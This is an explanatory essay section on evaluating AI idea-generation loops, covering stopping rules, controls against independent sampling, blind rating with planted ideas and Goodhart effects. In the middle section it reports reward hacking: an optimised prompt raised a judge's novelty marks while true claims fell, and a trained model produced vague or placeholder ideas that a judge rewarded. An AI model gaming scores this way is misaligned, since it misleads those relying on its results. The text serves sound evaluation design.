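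The rule of three suits survivors, which are much rarer. If n draws in a row produce nothing new, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses this rule to decide when to stop collecting conversations with AI agents. The confidence level is only approximate if someone checks after every draw, and the count must restart when the task changes.

In the example, the loop breaks even at one survivor per 2,000 paragraphs. Showing that the rate had fallen below that would take 6,000 paragraphs without a survivor. Those paragraphs would cost $3,000, which is more than the whole run should have cost. The number of distinct ideas gives an earlier warning because every paragraph contributes to it.

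### A loop against independent sampling

A continuous loop should produce more than the same model would if it started afresh each time. On multiple-choice maths questions, Tao and colleagues could not distinguish revision without outside information from simply sampling again. Independent sampling is therefore the natural control:

1. **Fix the measures.** Before the first run, the owner writes down that yield is the main measure, how duplicates will be merged, when each run ends and how large a difference would count as a win.
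2. **Choose the problems.** Each problem should have a reliable test, such as the planner's running time on fresh mornings, and no published solution that the model could remember.
3. **Equalise the cost.** Both methods use the same model, source texts and computing budget. The loop can reuse its earlier output, while each independent sample starts without it.
4. **Plant known ideas.** The owner mixes disguised published methods, reworded copies and nonsense into both sets. A few unpublished ideas that the company's engineers know to work go in as well.
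5. **Rate and test blind.** All ideas have the same format, and neither the raters nor the people running the tests know where an idea came from.
6. **Compare whole runs.** Ideas within a loop depend on one another, so each method needs many separate runs.

Each method should get the same number of tokens, because methods given the same number of calls can write very different amounts. Li and Chen proposed a similar comparison of five methods and tried it on three problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With equal calls, two conventional loops wrote 13,000 to 14,000 tokens per run, while their own loop wrote about 5,000 and lost to both. Their protocol now gives each method 12,000 output tokens, though they have not run the full comparison. If daydreaming takes 20 times as much compute as ordinary use, as Gwern guessed it might, the control must also get 20 times as much.

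A method's apparent advantage can disappear when it is compared with a control that uses fewer tokens. Yang and Shi let GPT-6 Astra read the results of 100 small experiments before it proposed hypotheses about a network's training settings. This worked better than asking for ten hypotheses directly, but a single request for 40 did about as well and used 11,000 tokens instead of 17,400.

The test should also check whether the generator already knows the target paper or can find it online. Li and Chen asked the generator to write each target paper's abstract from its title alone, and dropped three of 29 candidates because the result was too close to the real abstract. In the trial, web searches returned the target paper for two of the three problems.

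The ratings could follow the method in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), in which Gemini 3.1 Pro compared 1,200 pairs of proposals in both orders. Gemini wrote none of the proposals and was not told which model had written each one. Li and Chen would count a preference only if it was the same in both orders, and would have PhD students judge 40 of the pairs as a check.

The planted ideas show how far to trust the raters. Let d be the share of planted old ideas that they recognise as old, a the share of planted new ideas that they wrongly call old, and m the share of the method's own ideas that they call new. The true share of new ideas is then approximately

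t = (m − (1 − d)) / (d − a)

If the raters call 60% of the loop's ideas new, recognise 70% of the planted old ideas and mistake 10% of the planted new ones for old, then t, the true share of new ideas, is 50%. This works only if the planted ideas are about as hard to recognise as the loop's. Liu and Zhai's results suggest including some planted old ideas whose parts come from several papers, since most automatic measures miss those.

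Raters who see one idea at a time can't tell whether a method keeps producing the same kind of idea. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that a system's individual ideas can score well on novelty while the whole pool becomes less varied. The comparison should also report how many distinct ideas each method produced across all its runs.

Chance alone can produce a sizable difference in the number of survivors. If independent sampling produces 32, the loop would need about 50 to make chance an unlikely explanation, and more if its survivors tend to come from the same few runs. In Yang and Shi's study of selection, counting each distinct claim once reduced the gain from 1.77 to 0.60 true claims per run.

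Choosing the measures beforehand prevents the owner from picking a flattering one later, but it doesn't make them valid. Yang and Shi's original surprise score produced a gain for the Claude models in pre-registered tests, but the score was biased, and the gain did not hold up when they corrected it.

### How a loop can raise each score

Goodhart's law states that a measure can stop being good once it becomes a target. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) mentions three ways this can happen: selection, causal intervention and adversarial behaviour. In a loop, selection picks out the ideas that a score happens to overrate. Intervention raises the score by changing something, such as an idea's length, without improving the idea. Adversarial behaviour exploits a weakness in the scoring.

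| Measure | Ways to raise it without a better idea | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| New phrases | Use synonyms | Compare meanings |
| Distance from earlier work | Add padding, stay vague or write nonsense | Give credit only to ideas that pass a test |
| Judge's or expert's rating | Write more, avoid obvious truths or omit citations | Use raters that the loop has never met |
| Change in expectations | Choose an ignorant observer or weak evidence | Repeat the test with an informed observer |
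| Test result | Exploit something that the evaluator doesn't check | Test again on fresh cases with a separate evaluator |
| Matches with later work | Propose whatever is popular | Compare with obvious extensions of current work |

Yang and Shi again provide the clearest evidence. They had Claude Opus 5.5 repeatedly rewrite an idea generator's instructions to raise a judge's marks for novelty and quality. The marks rose for all three generators they tested, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, while the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%. The new instructions banned two kinds of claim "because experts find them obvious", and these were the kinds most often true.

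The ban doesn't explain the whole fall. On the benchmark about training settings, 35% to 43% of the new claims were true, compared with 80% to 96% when the same models made the same kind of claim without the new instructions. These results come from one set of instructions produced by one optimisation run, so they don't show how often the problem occurs.

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters to propose research ideas, and rewarded it when a judge found that an idea matched a real paper's abstract. Some outputs became very long, vague or full of irrelevant detail. Others contained only a placeholder instead of an idea. The judge could see the abstract, so it filled in the missing idea itself and rewarded the match.

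When a single call to a judge model decided each reward, 15% of the rewards given on a set of 177 labelled examples were mistakes. A group of judge models that discussed each idea made no such mistakes on the same set. But even if all 177 examples had earned a reward, seeing no mistakes would only show, by the rule of three, that the error rate is below about 1.7% with 95% confidence. A model trained further on these rewards could still learn to exploit the judges' remaining errors.

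One defence is to count novelty only after an idea has passed a test. *ExTra* (2026) does this when training language models, by giving unusual answers a bonus only if they are correct. The musical keys would earn nothing under this rule. The rule can't help with ideas that have no test.

Another defence is a held-out measure, which the owner calculates but never feeds into the loop. If the visible score rises while the held-out one falls, the loop is probably exploiting the visible score. In Yang and Shi's study, the share of true claims served as the held-out measure. Their surprise measure would have been a poor substitute, because on one benchmark it rose along with the judge's marks for two of the three generators. A held-out measure should therefore fail for different reasons from the visible one. It also loses its value if the owner keeps adjusting the loop until the held-out score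 improves, so it makes sense to save one test for the end.

### Ideas that are slow or out of fashion

Every filter also discards good ideas, some kinds more than others. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) notes that novelty scores based on density can penalise ideas in crowded fields, so the owner should rank each idea against others in its field. Judges and searches may work against ideas that few people have written about. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* cites evidence that AI makes individual researchers more productive while their work clusters around established topics. A loop that keeps only ideas that current models rate highly could add to this clustering.

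In the example with two independent filters, the more than 9,900 rejected ideas include 18 of the 50 good ones. Testing 200 random rejects would have only about a 30% chance of finding any of those 18, but it would help reveal a filter that was failing badly.

Lost ideas are easier to find among the paragraphs on which the two filters disagree. If both filters mark all ten thousand paragraphs, they disagree on about 960, which include 16 of the 18 lost ideas. The roughly 9,000 paragraphs that both filters reject contain only two. Part of the testing budget should therefore go to ideas that only one filter accepted. This takes extra work because the second filter has to mark every paragraph, and it works less well when the filters tend to miss the same ideas.

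Some ideas can't be tested yet because the data don't exist or the experiment would take years. The owner can keep these in a separate list, with a note of what would make each one testable. A scheme for routing vans by live road temperature, for example, might have to wait until the city installs sensors. Checking the list once a year would take very little time.
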